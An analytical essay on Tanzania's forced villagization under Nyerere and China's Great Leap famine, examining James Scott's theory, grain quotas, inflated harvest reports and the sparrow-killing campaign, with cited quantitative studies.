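Mainland Tanzania, which had more than 120 ethnic groups, became independent from Britain in 1961. In 1967 its 12 million people were spread over nearly a million square kilometers. Almost all of them lived in the countryside, most in scattered hamlets. Nyerere wanted them to live and farm together, which he called *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood".

Nyerere had already seen planned settlements fail. Coulson describes about a thousand settlements that formed spontaneously in 1962 and 1963. The government abandoned them and concentrated on at most 40 supervised ones. An unpublished official report judged the supervised settlements a disastrous waste because they had too much equipment, too much free food and poor plans. In 1968 some local politicians began creating villages by force. Nyerere responded that October with a paper insisting that "No-one can be forced into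 an ujamaa village". If 20 people discussed the idea and only 7 wanted to go ahead, he wrote, the village should begin with 7.

This is very different from high modernism, and Scott could have written much of it. But Nyerere had less respect than Scott for the way peasants already lived. *Ujamaa Vijijini in the 1960s* (Ibbott, 2021) quotes his 1967 complaint that villagers' energies were "wasted on gossip, dancing and drinking". In his 1962 inaugural address, he had said that people must live in proper villages before they could start using tractors. He believed that peasants had to develop themselves and that they had to do it in villages, but he could easily hold both beliefs only as long as peasants chose to live in villages.

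In 1960 a young man, Ntimbanjayo Millinga, inspired by Nyerere's writing, set off with about 14 friends to found a village at Litowa, in the southern district of Ruvuma. The Land's *Ujamaa Undermined* reports that they faced lions while clearing the land and made decisions by consensus instead of voting. Ibbott joined them as an adviser in 1963 but stayed out of their decision-making meetings. Litowa and other villages formed the Ruvuma Development Association to market their crops, educate their children and run small workshops. Nyerere used the association as a model for his national policy. *Rereading Ujamaa, rethinking freedom* (Wanga, 2025) describes an exchange in which villagers put his ideas into practice and he tried to codify what they had done.

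In 1969 TANU, the only legal party, banned the association, and the authorities confiscated its property. This destroyed the best working example of the party's own policy. The stated reason was that the association had become a focus of opposition, but Coulson suspects that its real offense was acting independently of officials. Nyerere apparently approved the ban because he wanted all villages to advance together rather than have a few form an elite.

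The ban also raises a problem for Scott's fourth condition, a weak society. Peasants in Ruvuma had managed to organize, but the party broke up their association when it became strong enough to be a nuisance, and a 1975 law abolished the existing local cooperatives as well. The authoritarian state had therefore partly produced society's weakness, so the third and fourth conditions are not independent causes.

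### From bait to orders

From 1969 the government offered services to any group willing to work together and call itself an ujamaa village. Coulson points out that villages could therefore get a lot of aid while producing very little. The next year Nyerere sent out planning teams, which spent a few days at most in each village and drew up unrealistic targets. In Iringa, an energetic regional commissioner named Klerruu increased the number of villages from 22 to 629 in about a year. He also confronted the region's commercial maize farmers, and one of them shot him on Christmas Day 1971.

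Jacobin's *Visions of Tanzanian Socialism* (2015) concludes that years of patient explanation failed to win broad support. On November 6, 1973, Nyerere ordered people to live in villages by the end of 1976.

Carlitz and colleagues date compulsion to the end of 1969, citing a presidential circular from that year. But the passage Coulson quotes from the circular instructs officials only to emphasize the advantages of village life. Coulson's date is better for national policy. However, officials had been forcing some people to move since 1968 and threatening many more since 1971, so the earlier period was less voluntary than Nyerere's papers suggest.

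The moves of 1974 were fast. By October, leaders in the Mwanza region were reporting that more than a million peasants there had moved. The new villages had to be along main roads, and officials applied this rule regardless of its effect on farming. In Karagwe, they moved people from the fertile valleys up to the roads along the hilltops. In nearby Kibondo, they moved people from fertile hills down to the road below. In Mwanza, they built houses on the best cotton land.

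This closely matches what Scott's theory predicts. Officials chose sites that were easy for them to reach, and this rule led to opposite mistakes in two neighboring places. Farmers in either place could have told them which land was fertile. According to a United Nations University account, planners also had not fully considered the environmental effects and assumed that the benefits of village life would follow more or less automatically.

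The Citizen's *Nyerere's 'ujamaa' villages as economic development clusters* puts the number of people moved at 8 million, in 8,200 villages. A review quoted on 49th Shelf's page for *Government of Development*, a book about the program, says the government compelled about 13 million people, roughly three-quarters of the population, to live in registered villages between 1968 and 1977. The larger figure probably includes many people who already lived in villages that the government then registered. Most moves were under 8 kilometers and met no violent resistance, but a move of 8 kilometers could leave a family up to two hours' walk from its old fields.

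### Drought, oil or policy

Tanzania imported more than 25,000 tons of maize in 1973. Between March 1974 and September 1975 it imported food worth 1,200 million shillings, or about $170 million at the time. In August 1974 Nyerere warned that the country would not have enough foreign currency to import food the following year.

There were other possible causes besides the villages. The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* quotes a New York Times report from the period that blamed two years of drought and a disrupted world economy, including a steep rise in oil prices from late 1973. Oil prices help explain why Tanzania struggled to pay for food imports, but they don't explain why a farming country needed so many.

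The case for drought as the cause of the food shortages is weaker than it first appears. In 1975 Coulson considered drought part of the reason for the maize imports of 1973. But another United Nations University account reports that he found the decade's rainfall figures do not support drought as the explanation for the shortages. Readings from 108 weather stations, which Carlitz and colleagues used for a different purpose, give this finding some support. In the 1974 planting season, rainfall in the driest of their 52 districts was about 0.6 standard deviations below normal, which farmers could expect roughly one year in four. The average shortfall across the districts was close to zero. However, these figures leave out 1973, and estimating rainfall between stations can hide a local drought.

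The order to move came in November 1973, so it can't have caused that year's imports. Coulson attributes some of them to earlier resettlement campaigns in places like Ismani, where commercial farmers had grown maize. In 1974 farmers planted less food, and most districts revived colonial rules that set a minimum area for each family to cultivate. In Dodoma, the plan was to bar farmers from buses and trains unless they had a party card showing that they had cultivated six acres for each wife. Such rules suggest that officials blamed too little planting as well as too little rain.

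Kjaerby, in *Agricultural Productivity and Surplus Production in Tanzania*, proposes a more gradual cause. As peasants farm the same land more intensively, they usually get more from each hectare but less from each day's work. This could explain long stagnation, though not a sudden shortage. Crowding families together along roads would probably have made the stagnation worse.

Export crops were also in trouble before the compulsory moves. Coffee production fell by 3.1 percent a year between 1969 and 1974, while the plan had called for growth of 6 percent, according to United Nations University figures. The villages are unlikely to explain the decline, because the program had little effect in several areas where farmers grew a lot of cash crops and already lived close together.

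Resettlement therefore probably did more than the weather to reduce food supplies in 1974 and 1975, but it explains less of what happened before and after. Peasants responded by expanding the area under food crops from 2.75 million hectares in 1975 to 4.46 million in 1980. *Politics and the Food Production Crisis in Tanzania* describes an apparent recovery from 1976 to 1979, followed by another food crisis in 1980. By then Tanzania had also fought a war with Uganda.

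Tanzania more or less met all four of Scott's conditions but had no famine on the Soviet or Chinese scale, so the conditions are not sufficient for disaster if "disaster" means mass death. An important difference was how the government responded to the shortage. The Soviet government took a larger share of a shrinking harvest, while Tanzania's government bought food abroad and in October 1974 sent party leaders to the regions to find out how the moves were affecting supplies.

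### What the villages left behind

The strongest evidence of lasting success is that Carlitz and colleagues found a stronger national identity among people who had been schoolchildren under the program. Exposure to the program varied by district and age. By 1978, an average of 95 percent of a district's rural population lived in registered villages, but the figure was 52 percent in one district. People born between 1960 and 1971 were young enough for the new political education classes, which began in fourth grade, while people born between 1948 and 1959 were too old.

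The main sample was 849 people in surveys from 2005 and 2008. They had said whether they felt more Tanzanian or more a member of their ethnic group, which the researchers scored from 0 (only the ethnic group) to 1 (only Tanzanian). In simplified form, the equation is:

identity = β × (share living in villages × born 1960–71) + district + age group within each part of the country + other factors

Suppose the younger group scores 0.06 higher than the older one in a district with many planned villages, and 0.01 higher in a district with fewer. The difference, 0.05, is the estimated effect. Anything that made everyone in one district, or a whole generation, more patriotic cancels out.

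They found that national identity was 0.226 standard deviations stronger, or about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, when the share of people in villages was one standard deviation (8 percentage points) higher. The effect appeared only among people who had finished primary school, and people too old for the classes showed little sign of it. So the lessons seem to have changed people's loyalties, and living in the villages seems to have made the lessons more effective.

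The same people were more likely to agree that a government should look after its citizens like a parent. They also had lower incomes and less wealth than the older group, after the same adjustments. Their greater approval of one-party rule is less certain, since a result that large would occur about one time in seven if there were no effect.

Carlitz and colleagues compare a district with complete villagization to one with none, but no district was below 52 percent, so this comparison goes well beyond their data. They also knew only where people lived at the time of the survey, though they estimate that moves between districts could account for at most 36 percent of the effect.

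Some people who lived through the moves remember them fairly favorably. A man from a cattle-keeping community told African Arguments that they had been "really angry" at first, but that most came to see that living together brought better services. *Engendering Villagization*, based on women's accounts collected in the Lindi region in 2010 and 2014, also reports lasting benefits from forced resettlement. These memories are evidence about services, but weaker evidence that people came to accept being forced, because the program seems to have taught some villagers to defer to the government.

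This contradicts Scott less than it might seem to. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) points out that Scott's planners reshape society until they can understand it, and that they often succeed for their own administrative purposes. Tanzania's government did make its citizens easier to teach and govern, but it had also promised them a better living.

### Scott's critics

Every modern government simplifies the society it administers, because it can't vaccinate children or pay pensions without lists of who people are and where they live. In a reply to Scott published by Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong used an example from late Roman times to argue that people the state cannot see are at the mercy of local strongmen. The landlord Flavius Apion employed thugs who beat tenants when they displeased him, and the emperor Justinian could not stop it. The example also counts against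 DeLong's argument, because Apion headed Justinian's bureaucracy, and better records might only have helped him find his tenants.

Scott acknowledges that simplification is as vital to welfare and freedom as it is to a despot and that local customs often involve domination. He says he opposes only certain kinds of state. His position is reasonable, but successful programs also relied on simplification, so it can't explain much about why others became disasters.

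DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, had earlier read the book as the last stage of the Austrian economists' long argument against central planning. Scott rejects that reading because he thinks large companies simplify as drastically as states do, except that for them "simplification must pay". That exception could be an important safeguard, because a company that put its farms on the wrong hill would lose money and might stop. But Scott's own example of the German forests shows that the safeguard can be slow. The forests were very profitable until the second crop, and the peasants' losses never appeared in the accounts.

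The political scientist Russell Hardin blamed the failure of collectivization on incentives rather than missing knowledge. If a hundred families share a harvest equally, a family that works an extra hundred hours gets the product of only one. This probably explains why communal fields did badly in Tanzania's early villages. It explains less about 1974, because officials had been giving up on communal farming since about 1971 and families in many of the new villages farmed for themselves. Scott's explanation fits the badly chosen sites better.

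A more serious weakness is that Scott picked cases that had failed. Another political scientist, David Laitin, complained in a review that an author who can choose from all of history can too easily find confirming evidence. Scott had drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge American program of dams and regional development that began in 1933, but he cut it because the book was too long. It would have been the book's best test of his theory, because the planners had high-modernist ambitions but worked in a country with elections and courts.

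Scott admits that by making such a strong case he risked the hubris he criticizes in planners. But his account of how schemes fail doesn't depend entirely on his choice of cases. Coulson described the misplaced villages of Karagwe and Kibondo more than twenty years before Scott's book appeared, and had no theory of legibility to prove. The Tanzanian evidence shows how simplification did harm there, but it does not show that all four conditions are necessary everywhere. To test that, Scott would have needed to look for disasters that happened without one of them.

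## Fixed quotas and false reports: how a poor harvest became the Great Leap famine

The planners Scott describes often succeeded in making a society easier for officials to see. The Chinese government merged nearly all of the country's farms into communes in 1958, but within a year it was badly wrong about how much grain the communes were growing. Two errors in the design of its institutions helped turn that mistake into a famine.

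One was a rigid rule, such as China's grain quotas, that fixed in advance what officials had to do and gave nobody a quick way to change it when the facts changed. The other was a reporting chain that rewarded good news. Officials' careers or safety depended on the figures they sent up, and their superiors acted on those figures before checking them.

In China, reported harvests helped to determine grain quotas, so an official who exaggerated could commit his county to delivering grain it had never grown. Inflated reports do little damage if the state takes only the grain it finds in storage, and a fixed quota is mostly harmless if it is low or based on an honest forecast.

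### What the Great Leap changed

Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. He wanted China to outproduce Britain and to reach communism before the Soviet Union did, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. About four-fifths of the population lived in the countryside, so rural areas had to supply most of the labor, food and export earnings for the new industry.

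Until 1958, most peasants farmed in cooperatives of 20 to 200 households, which they could in principle leave. By the end of that year, according to Kasahara and Li (2017) in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, there were 24,000 communes averaging 5,000 households each, and membership was compulsory. The government virtually eliminated private food markets. Communal canteens served free meals, and peasants no longer earned more by working harder.

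About 41 million workers, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming within a year. Some 17 million of them went to make iron and steel or do other heavy industrial work in the countryside, much of it at small "backyard" furnaces, and 16 million moved to the cities. Lin and Yang give these figures in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* (1998) and add that the workers who left were usually the best ones.

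The 1958 harvest was good, but officials claimed it was miraculous. In December the party's Central Committee announced a harvest of 375 million tons of grain, twice the 1957 figure, according to Alexander's *The Great Famine*. Later statistics put the true harvest at 200 million tons. Believing that China had solved its grain problem, Mao proposed growing grain on only a third of the sown area, and in 1959 the area under grain fell by nearly 10 percent.

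The grain harvest dropped to 170 million tons in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. The state took 64 million tons in 1959, up from 46 million in 1957, and had more than doubled its net grain exports to about 4 million tons. It did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported.

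### Why the death toll is so uncertain

Official death rates support only the lowest estimates in the range of 16.5 to 45 million excess deaths. The national rate was 11.1 per thousand in 1956–57, then 14.6, 25.4 and 14.2 in the three famine years, a total of 20.9 extra deaths per thousand over the earlier rate. In a population of about 660 million, that is roughly 14 million people. If the normal rate was instead the 10.0 per thousand of 1962–63, the total is about 16 million.

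Higher estimates depend on how many deaths officials failed to register. In 1981, before the 1982 census was available, the demographer Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million deaths. Basil Ashton and colleagues used that census, an earlier one, and birth and death records to estimate 30 million, though they counted from 1958 to 1962. A 1987 estimate from a fertility survey was 23 million. In 2010, the historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million from party archives, which suggested that the published local figures were too low.

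The famine also prevented or delayed 30 to 33 million births. People sometimes wrongly add these to the death toll.

### Why more people died where more grain grew

Meng and colleagues found that the famine in China was worst where farmland was good, the opposite of what one would expect. Their explanation is the best account of how the quotas worked.

They first asked whether the countryside had enough food. The first three rows below show their figures for 19 provinces where about 87 percent of the famine deaths occurred. The last row shows the national death rate for the following year, since people live mostly on the previous autumn's harvest.

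| Harvest year | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest, million tons | 133 | 142 | 123 | 106 |
| Share taken by the state | 15% | 19% | 24% | 19% |
| Food left per rural person, calories a day | 2,802 | 2,842 | 2,329 | 2,168 |
| Deaths per 1,000 in the next year | 12.0 | 14.6 | 25.4 | 14.2 |

By their estimate, people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. The second figure seems low for people doing months of farm work, but even in 1959 rural people kept more food on average than either amount. They kept slightly less the next year, but far fewer died. Average food supply therefore cannot explain the deaths, and some places must have had much less than others.

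Other data suggest that the countryside was short of food on average, as well as unequally supplied. In *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, He and Wu (2025) collected county records and found that the average county kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person in the famine years, or about 1,620 calories a day. The inequality is clear from Kasahara and Li's data, in which the worst-hit tenth of counties had 52 percent of the excess deaths.

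Meng and colleagues then compared provinces. They did not trust the grain figures from the Great Leap, so they estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land, population and suitability for grain, using the relationship between these and output in other years. In simplified form, their equation is:

log deaths next year = a × log grain + b × (log grain × famine) + population + urban population + year

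Here "famine" equals 1 for the harvests of 1958 to 1960 and 0 otherwise. The estimate of a was close to zero, which means that in normal years a province's grain output had no clear relationship with deaths. But b was 0.148, so during the famine a province with 10 percent more grain per person had about 1.4 percent more deaths.

Nineteen provinces is a small sample, so they also looked at 511 counties. Lacking county death rates, they used the 1990 census to see how many people born in each year had survived. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born around the famine, even compared with other counties in the same province. This measure misses deaths among the elderly and cannot separate deaths from births that never happened, but officials in 1959 could not have falsified it.

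The quotas explain this. The government often based them on harvests from two or more years earlier. It tried to take almost everything above what a place needed for food and seed, so it took a larger share from places that grew more.

In an invented example, two villages each need 60 units of grain. The government expects one to grow 150 and the other 80, and it sets each village's quota at the expected harvest minus 70. Both harvests then come in 20 percent below expectations.

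| | Richer village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 150 | 80 |
| Quota | 80 | 10 |
| Actual harvest | 120 | 64 |
| Grain left | 40 | 54 |

The richer village still grows nearly twice as much as the poorer one, but it has less to eat. Each village keeps 70 units minus the amount by which its harvest fell short of what was expected. The same percentage drop is a larger shortfall in the richer village because its expected harvest was larger. If officials had waited for the harvest and taken only what exceeded 70 units in each village, they would have collected 50 units from the richer village and none from the poorer one. Nobody would have starved, but the cities would have received 50 units instead of 90.

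If local officials have also exaggerated, so that the government expects 10 percent more from each village, the quotas rise to 95 and 18. That leaves the richer village with 25 units and the poorer one with 46. The exaggeration takes almost twice as much extra grain from the richer village as from the poorer one.

### How much the quotas explain

To estimate how many deaths this mechanism caused, Meng and colleagues calculated each province's shortfall by subtracting its probable harvest from the harvest the government would have expected. Death rates were roughly level where the harvest met expectations and rose as the shortfall increased. The researchers then predicted how many fewer people would have died if every shortfall had been zero. The reduction equaled 43 percent of the excess deaths, or 32 percent after adjusting for how zealously each province had carried out the Great Leap.

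Most of this effect came from differences in the shortfall between provinces. If every province had been short by the average amount, about 15 kilograms per person, their model predicts there would have been almost no extra deaths.

The weakest part of the study is its measurement of politics. Meng and colleagues used five indicators of provincial zeal, such as participation in canteens and growth in steel production, and found that none of them explained much. But a crude measure of zeal will seem to explain little even if zeal was important. Kasahara and Li also object that the main tests of the quotas' rigidity compare provinces without adjusting for their permanent differences. Their own study uses actual death rates from 1,803 counties and adjusts for permanent differences among them. They still found that procurement became more rigid during the Great Leap and took more heavily from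 productive places. They estimate that keeping the 1957 procurement policy would have reduced excess deaths in 1960 by 27 percent.

Local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages, and a fixed quota gave them less reason to lie because it did not depend on the current year's report. A more responsive system would also have been hard to run, since about seven men in Beijing made nearly every procurement decision and many villages had no telephone. The danger came from combining a fixed quota with an attempt to take nearly the whole surplus, which left no margin for a bad forecast. After the famine, the government kept the system but reduced its take from almost 30 percent of output at the peak to about 10 percent by 1965. Harvests fell again in later years, though never by as much, and there was no further famine.

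Party leaders knew from Soviet experience that taking too much grain from peasants was dangerous. Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* describes how Stalin's officials had to treat grain deliveries as their "first commandment", whatever the harvest. In 1957 Mao himself warned party members not to take too much, as Stalin had.

### Why officials sent good news

Fear is part of the answer. In 1957 the party invited criticism and then punished the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. It labeled nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent many to labor camps or farms. Criticizing the grain policy was one of the main reasons people were labeled. In the 83 counties with records of victims' occupations, 60 percent of the victims were government officials. The purge also removed many of the statisticians who could have checked the harvest figures.

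He and Wu tested whether the purge made the surviving officials more reckless. They collected the number of purge victims in about 1,400 counties and compared how grain deliveries and deaths changed after the Great Leap began. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to be left with less than a minimum ration after deliveries. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the county with 55 victims. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to report impossible harvests, and their exaggerations were larger.

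Before 1957, the heavily purged counties showed no such differences, which makes it less likely that they were simply badly run. But the effect on deaths is modest. The study also compares counties that had more purge victims with counties that had fewer, so it can't measure any fear the purge caused equally across the whole country.

From 1958 the government also assigned most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all of the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared neighboring counties with different targets, since these counties should otherwise be similar. They found that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, a very large effect given that the national death rate that year was 25 per thousand.

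The best-known explanation for the differences between provinces is their leaders' ambition. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, the rank below. As Farley (2011) summarizes the reasoning in *Displays of Loyalty*, a full member could hardly hope to rise further, because the Politburo above him consisted mostly of the party's founders and veterans of its early wars. An alternate member could realistically become a full one, so he had more to gain by impressing Beijing. Kung and Chen found that excess procurement was about 3 percent higher under alternate members, and that rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

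Those numbers are no longer safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*'s editors warned in a 2023 *Expression of Concern* that the article might contain errors that make its core findings "unreliable". The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the original analysis. Other scholars had already cited the result widely, and Meng and colleagues took one of their five indicators of zeal from the same data.

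*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a narrower test, comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. It found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average gap between the two groups. The ambition hypothesis is still plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about quotas or the purge.

### Why the harvest fell

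The poor harvest and the famine had different causes, though people often confuse them. In the two-village example, the same harvest could have fed everyone under a different rule.

Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), used provincial data to estimate how farm output depended on labor, land, other inputs and weather, and how the food left to peasants in one year affected farming in the next. They attribute 61 percent of the fall in output to the government moving resources from farms to industry and taking too much grain. Excessive procurement left peasants hungry and also reduced the next harvest, because hungry people worked less and ate their seed.

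In their review of the research, Lin and Yang favor another cause, the loss of the right to leave. Hard workers in a voluntary cooperative can quit if their neighbors are idle, and this threat helps keep everyone working. Compulsory communes removed it. Farm efficiency fell suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until the communes ended around 1980, long after the backyard furnaces had gone. Their explanation is well supported for the long stagnation but accounts for less of the sudden collapse, because output partly recovered while the communes still existed.

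Bad weather seems to explain only a small part of the famine, though the government blamed it for a long time. Kasahara and Li estimate that with 1957's weather, only 10 percent of the excess deaths in 1960 would have been avoided. Natural disasters hit about 15 percent of the sown area in 1959–61, twice the share in the preceding three years, but they also hit 13 percent in 1962 and 1963 and did little harm to the harvest in those years.

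The canteens probably made later shortages worse rather than starting the famine. Some scholars have blamed them for starting it because peasants with free meals ate months of grain in weeks, which certainly happened in some villages. But most communes formed only in the autumn of 1958, at about the time of a good harvest, and death rates fell that year in 16 of 28 provinces.

### Cities first

City residents had a legal right to a grain ration, while peasants were entitled only to what was left after the state took its quota. *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959-61* (Lin and Yang, 2000) examines how much this difference contributed to the famine, using data from 28 provinces for 1954 to 1966. It uses the rural share of the population to measure how many people lacked a guaranteed ration.

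In normal years, neither the rural share of the population nor the food supply affected death rates. In the famine years, a 10 percent larger rural share raised the death rate by 6.39 percent, and a 10 percent drop in food per person raised it by 4.7 percent, according to their 1998 review, which uses figures from an earlier version of the study. Lacking a right to food was therefore somewhat more dangerous than living where food was scarcer.

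This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that there were more deaths where there was more grain, because Lin and Yang compared each province with its own past, while Meng and colleagues compared provinces with one another. Both results fit the two-village example, in which a village suffers when its harvest falls below normal, and suffers more if it is normally rich.

The two studies disagree about the role of cities. When Meng and colleagues added urban population to their test, they found an effect in the direction Lin and Yang expected, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The quotas explain which villages lost the most, but a preference for cities may explain why the state took so much grain in total.

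### Why the percentages exceed 100

Kasahara and Li estimated how much lower excess deaths in 1960 would have been if one factor at a time had stayed at its 1957 level. Deaths would have been 45 percent lower with 1957's farm output, 61 percent lower with its procurement rate, and 15 percent lower with its grain exports.

The first two figures already add up to more than 100 percent, which is possible when a disaster needs both of two causes. In the two-village example, either a normal harvest or a flexible quota would have prevented all of the hunger, so the poor harvest and the fixed quota each "explain" 100 percent of it. For the same reason, Meng and colleagues' figure of 32 to 43 percent does not mean that some other cause produced the remaining deaths by itself.

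### Fear, ambition or belief

According to most of these studies, the state took too much grain from a shrinking harvest. Their data reveal little about the motives of the officials who took it. The data would look the same whether an official delivered his county's last grain because he wanted promotion, feared a labor camp, or believed that peasants were hiding plenty more.

Provinces with fewer party members had larger famines, and researchers explain this in different ways. The political scientist Dali Yang suggested that people outside the party in those provinces were trying to earn membership by showing zeal. Lin and Yang reply that party members could just as easily have been the more zealous ones. They think the leaders of these provinces, many of which the Communists had conquered late, came from elsewhere and cared more about orders than about local people. Kasahara and Li found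 that exports did more harm in counties with fewer members, and they suggest that members helped the government verify shortages.

Appointments cause a similar problem. Kung suggests that Mao promoted some radical officials just before the Great Leap to encourage others. If so, a link between rank and procurement may partly reflect Mao's choice of officials rather than the effect of rank on their behavior.

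Sichuan's slogan was to put the center first and the locality second, and the province sent out large amounts of grain while its death rate reached 54 per thousand. Guangdong's leaders managed to reduce their deliveries, and the death rate there peaked at 15 per thousand. Survivors elsewhere recalled that village leaders handed over grain partly from fear and partly because they trusted the government, which had promised to end famine, to send some back.

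China's top leaders had ignored the concerns that the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, raised in 1959. In the summer of 1960, after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers, the Politburo decided to repay its Soviet loans in 5 years instead of 16, which meant exporting more food. Kasahara and Li quote Mao's response to worries about the hardship, in which he compared it to life at the party's wartime base: "The Yan'an period was hard too, but eating pepper didn't kill anybody." Mao knew by then that food was short, but the remark doesn't show whether he knew how many people were dying.

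## Warnings that were given and not heeded

Some village officials kept quiet about empty granaries in 1959, but other people told China's leaders that their plans were going wrong. After most disasters it is easy to find someone who predicted the outcome, but many of those predictions would have been little use at the time.

A warning counts as missed only if the critic named a particular harm and gave a reason to expect it, spoke while the plan could still change, and reached someone who could change it but who rejected or ignored the objection.

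A vague fear fails the first test because "this will end badly" fits almost any bad outcome. A lucky guess also fails, because the harm happens for a reason the critic never gave. Someone who opposed killing birds because it would anger heaven might have been right that the next harvest would be poor, but only by accident.

Hindsight is harder to rule out because people misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A letter written at the time is therefore much better evidence of a warning than an interview years afterward.

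Leaders can also miss a warning without being foolish. Ronald Neumann, a former US ambassador to Afghanistan, told SIGAR that before calling a decision a mistake, one has to ask whether the people who made it could reasonably have known better and whether they had a politically feasible alternative.

### The war on sparrows

In November 1955 Mao and a group of provincial leaders agreed on a farming plan that included wiping out "four pests" within seven years. The pests were rats, flies and mosquitoes, which spread disease, and sparrows, which ate grain. The ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin supported the plan in the *People's Daily* in January 1956, according to *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動*, a history of sparrow killing around the world (Geng 耿, 2023). Zheng admitted that sparrows feed insects to their young, but thought they did more harm than good over a whole year.

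The main objection came that October, at a zoologists' congress in Qingdao. *1958年,席卷全国的麻雀“清零”是如何终结的?* (2022), a Chinese blog post about how the campaign ended, says the biologist Zhu Xi told the meeting about a Prussian king who paid people to kill sparrows, then had to bring in birds from elsewhere after insects overran the orchards. Zhu accepted that sparrows were harmful in some seasons but said they were useful in others. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also cited cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to control pests, and that he asked for more research before any decision.

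The Prussian story was the weakest part of his case. Frank and colleagues date it to 1744, while the blog post gives 1774. In Geng's account, German authorities made people hand in a fixed number of sparrow heads each year from the early eighteenth century to the early nineteenth, which is hard to reconcile with the story of a king who quickly saw his mistake. The American example could also support the case for killing sparrows, since the US Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating them in 1889, after its researchers had cut open sparrows' stomachs to see what they ate.

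Zhu based the forecast on the fact, which even Zheng accepted, that sparrows eat insects in the breeding season. If people killed the birds, more insects would survive to eat the crops.

It is less clear how far up the objection reached. Most of the zoologists in Qingdao kept silent and some supported the killing, and the blog post concludes that top leaders paid little attention. Scientists then took the argument to the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, and in October 1957 a revised version of the farming plan said that people did not need to kill sparrows in cities and forests. So someone with authority had understood at least part of the objection. But by then the newspapers had stopped discussing the objection, because officials had begun to treat criticism of the campaign as "rightist".

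The exemption for cities meant little once the Great Leap began. At five in the morning on April 27, 1958, the people of Shanghai started chasing, trapping and shooting sparrows, and by the city's count they destroyed 251,624 birds and eggs. In Beijing, more than 2,000 scientists and staff of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined the hunt, and Zheng directed some of them. Crowds banged pots and drums to keep the birds in the air until they fell dead from exhaustion. The usual estimate is that people killed about two billion sparrows in two years, but VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers distrust the figure because local officials had reason to exaggerate.

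Insects spread through the countryside in 1959 and stripped the trees in many cities. On November 27 the Academy sent Mao a new report on sparrows. The report was cautious. According to Geng's summary, scientists disagreed about the bird, whose effects depended on the place and the season, and some preferred to talk about eliminating sparrow damage rather than sparrows. Mao had it circulated two days later. In March 1960 he told officials to stop killing sparrows and to put bedbugs on the list of pests instead.

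Geng argues that lost harvests, not the biologists, ended the campaign. The timing supports this, since officials had heard much the same argument from biologists three years earlier and did not act on it. The biologists did, however, provide an explanation for the insects when the leaders eventually wanted one.

### What the mistake cost

Nobody counted sparrows in the 1950s, so Frank and colleagues had to estimate where they had lived. They used modern sightings, together with data on climate and soil, to score how well each county suited the birds. They then compared harvests in 610 rural counties between 1954 and 1965. Their figures came from local histories that appeared decades later, when the compilers had less reason to exaggerate. In simplified form, their equation is:

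harvest = β × (sparrow score × campaign years) + county + year

As in the study of Tanzania's villages, the last two terms remove the effects of anything permanent about a place or common to the whole country in a given year. A negative β means that harvests fell more where there had been more sparrows to kill.

From 1958 to 1961, a county that scored one standard deviation higher than another on suitability for sparrows lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Harvests in the two kinds of county had not been diverging like this before the campaign. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did no worse in the counties more suitable for sparrows and later did clearly better. A drought or a shortage of farm workers would not easily produce that pattern.

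Officials had also raised these counties' grain quotas, apparently believing that killing the birds helped the harvest, and did not lower them until 1961. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still calling the campaign a clear success and claiming that yields were growing steadily. Ignoring Zhu therefore harmed these counties through both crop losses and higher quotas.

In 1960, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.3 more deaths per thousand people, about a tenth of the average death rate in the counties studied. Frank and colleagues apply their results to the whole country and attribute 19.6 percent of the lost crops and nearly two million deaths, about 6 percent of all famine deaths, to the killing of sparrows.

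The harvest results are more secure than the death toll. Across 1958–61, the link between the sparrow score and deaths was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although counties in the upper half of the scores had about five more deaths per thousand than the rest. The national totals also rest on the assumption that losses rose linearly with the score. Frank and colleagues treat the house sparrow as the dominant species, but the bird Zheng studied in the 1950s was the tree sparrow, the usual sparrow of Chinese villages. If they mapped the wrong bird, their score is less accurate than they suppose. Provinces with higher scores did report killing more sparrows, which gives the score some support.

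### Lushan

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Many of them had seen that the Great Leap was in trouble. In Time's *No Dissent*, someone who followed the meetings closely remembers that the mood was upbeat at the start and that people expected the Central Committee to correct its most radical policies.

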